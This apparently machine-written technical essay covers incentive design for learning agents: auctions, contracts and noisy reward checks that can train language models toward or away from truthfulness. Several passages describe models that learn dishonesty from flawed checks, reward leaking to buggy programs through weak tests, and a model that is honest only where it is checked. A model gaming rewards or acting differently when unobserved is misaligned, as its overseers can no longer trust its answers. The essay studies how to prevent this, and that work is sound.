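The seller can reduce the loss to about √T by running only the strict auction until the bidders are truthful, then a second-price auction for the remaining rounds. She has to decide in advance when to switch, since bidders could otherwise gain by influencing the timing. No schedule can improve on √T by more than a constant factor, because bidders with a learning rate of 1/√T need about √T rounds to change their bids much under any truthful auction.

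Ignoring constants, the loss over 100 million rounds is about 1 million with a fixed auction and 10,000 with a switch. But the constants are large. On the grid of tenths, the lottery alone would have to run for 18 million of those rounds to reach the same odds of 100 to 1.

A small margin also offers little protection against side payments. Kolumbus and colleagues found that users of learning agents have an incentive to make such payments. In the 1% mixture, bidding 0 costs the lower-value bidder 0.000625 per round. If a rival pays it 0.001 for each such bid, bidding 0 again becomes more profitable than bidding truthfully.

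### Whether truthfulness lasts after the switch

The proof that one switch is enough relies on exact feedback. In the second-price phase, the truthful bid never earns less than any other bid, so its accumulated lead can't shrink, and a multiplicative-weights bidder stays truthful.

Noisy feedback can erase the truth's lead over a tied alternative. Suppose a learner enters the second phase choosing the truth 99% of the time over one tied alternative. If its learning rate is 0.01 and the measured difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, then after about 850,000 rounds there is a 16% chance that the learner is more likely to choose the false option than the truth. A language model faces this risk when raters score its tied answers inconsistently, unlike a bidder that always loses.

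Many training methods also gradually weaken earlier learning, for example by shrinking all parameters slightly at each update. If this reduces the log-odds of truthfulness by one millionth of their current value each round, a learner that starts out 99% truthful is 84% truthful after a million rounds and 56% after three million. Keeping the 1% lottery running wouldn't prevent this. At a learning rate of 0.01, the lottery's effect balances the shrinkage when the learner chooses the truthful bid over the nearest underbid 56% of the time. Holding the learner at 99% would take a lottery weight of about 18%.

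Even without noise, a learned bid can stop being truthful when the bidders' values change. Suppose the lower-value advertiser's value rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after the switch, while its rival still bids close to 1. An agent that learned to bid 0.5 still loses every auction and has no reason to raise its bid. The seller could repeat the lottery phase from time to time, but she would pay for it each time.

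### The same repair in other mechanisms

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) uses a similar mixture for a wide range of group decisions without money. Its main mechanism gives each person so little influence that nobody can gain much by lying. This guarantee is weaker than a tie because a lie may still earn slightly more than the truth, so the paper adds a rarely used component that punishes lies by more than the main mechanism can reward them.

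In one of their examples, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes. Each candidate values the programmes at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The government usually favours the pair that the candidates' reports support most, but occasionally it picks a pair at random and assigns each candidate to whichever of the two she ranked higher. A candidate who misstates her ranking gets the worse programme for at least one of the three possible pairs, so she loses at least 1/3 on average when the pair is random. If a lie could gain her at most 0.001 in the main mechanism, picking the pair at random in slightly more than 0.3% of cases makes honesty strictly better.

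At that frequency, the margin is barely above zero, so a learner would need more random choices, each of which may fund the wrong programmes.

Some newer mechanisms provide only the weaker guarantee. For example, *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) considers agents that can manipulate the updates they contribute to a shared training process, and proves that no agent can gain more than ε by doing so. A gain of that size could still teach a learner to be dishonest, so ε has to be small compared with the gains that training can detect.

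### Designing for agents that don't fully optimize

Contract theorists have started to replace the assumption that agents break ties in the principal's favor. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that the agent may take any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best one. The principal designs the contract for whichever of these actions is worst for the principal.

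The principal can make a contract robust by moving each payment a fraction α of the way towards what the result is worth to her. An action that would have reduced her profit under the old contract now also costs the agent α times that reduction. An agent that tolerates a loss of up to δ can therefore reduce her old profit by at most δ/α. She also gives up a fraction α of her profit through the higher payments. With α = √δ and all amounts scaled to lie between 0 and 1, her total loss is at most 2√δ − δ.

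The cost can be much lower than the general bound. In the contract example with results worth 0, 1 and 7, raising the payment for the best result from 3 to 3.3 makes high effort better for the agent than moderate effort by 0.1. The increase costs the principal 0.25, while the bound allows a loss of about 1.57.

A designer could use this approach for a learned policy by setting δ to the largest advantage the policy might fail to learn. For example, multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.01 needs an advantage of about 0.0046 to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the better action in 100,000 rounds. Planning for the worst action within δ of the best may waste money if the starting policy already favours a good one.

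Scaling up rewards is a less useful remedy for learners than for people. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, study a client who pays a powerful computer to solve a problem and checks the answer with little computation. They worry that an honest provider may earn only "a fraction of a cent more" than a dishonest one. Multiplying all payments by 100 also multiplies this difference by 100, which could persuade a company to be honest. But for a policy-gradient learner, it also multiplies the noise and has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Under GRPO, it changes almost nothing, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation.

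A more thorough check can raise the margin relative to the noise. In the protocols by Chen and colleagues, a client who reads only a tiny part of the input can guarantee a penalty for wrong answers, but the penalty shrinks as the problem grows. Some protocols keep the penalty constant if the client reads the whole input, and the client still needs little memory.

Designers also need a safety margin for mistakes in their own assumptions. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) shows this for workers who label images and are paid according to how their labels compare. The cheapest mechanism gives them just enough reason to work honestly if the designer has judged their skill correctly. In one case where she misjudges it, honest work earns 9/160 (about 0.056), less than its cost of 0.1. A simpler, more expensive mechanism works whenever the workers are equally accurate and right at least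 66% of the time. The paper proposes starting with a wide safety margin and narrowing it as the designer collects data about the workers.

### When the check is wrong

In an auction, the lottery makes truthful bids strictly better without anyone else needing to know the bidders' values, but rewarding true answers normally requires someone to judge whether they are true. The Brier reward for stated confidence, for example, relied on training questions with known answers.

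Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the check makes mistakes. Let J be the share of correct answers that the check accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is then also the difference in average reward between a correct and a wrong answer, so it is the margin. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and σ the standard deviation of the reward, GRPO on average changes p at the rate

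−η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ.

The sign of J determines the direction of learning. The table applies the formula to a check on truthfulness, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| True answers accepted | False answers accepted | J | Updates for false answers to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 3,400 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.1 | 33,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | No systematic change |
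| 90% | 95% | −0.05 | False answers increase |

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

A check that accepts most false answers can therefore still train a policy to be honest, though slowly, as long as it accepts true answers more often. If it accepts false answers even slightly more often than true ones, it trains the policy to be dishonest. A designer can estimate J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, before training by running the check on answers she already knows to be true or false. If the check accepts 90% of true answers and 85% of false ones, she needs about 350 of each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

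J can be positive on average but zero or negative on particular questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with real software tests that accept some wrong programs. As the theory predicts when J is positive, wrong programs did not become more common on average in any of three model families. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks the researchers could identify in advance. A designer should therefore measure J separately for different kinds of question, especially those on which the raters may share a misconception.

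### Leaving the tie in place

If the check is unreliable, it may be better to keep the tie and rely on an honest starting policy. Suppose a model starts out truthful on 90% of questions, and raters recognize the true answer on 97%. If the model learned perfectly from a strict reward for the answer raters consider true, its truthfulness would rise to 97%. But if it had started at 99%, the same reward would lower its truthfulness to 97%.

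The remaining errors would also be harder to find. Under a tie, raters would recognize many of the model's false answers as false, so a later audit can catch them. After training on the raters' judgements, the model's only remaining false answers are ones the raters believe. Those errors may also fall on difficult questions, where people most need the model's help.

Relying on the starting policy also has risks. A KL penalty would preserve any dishonesty already in that policy, and without the penalty, the balance between tied answers can drift with no change in reward.

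The designer could make truthful answers earn strictly more reward where the check is reliable, leave truthfulness out of the reward elsewhere, and use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting policy on the unchecked questions. The model shouldn't be able to tell the two groups of questions apart easily, or it may learn to be honest only where someone checks. She would also need to measure whether the model stays honest on the unchecked questions, using a small set that she keeps out of training and whose answers she knows from another source.
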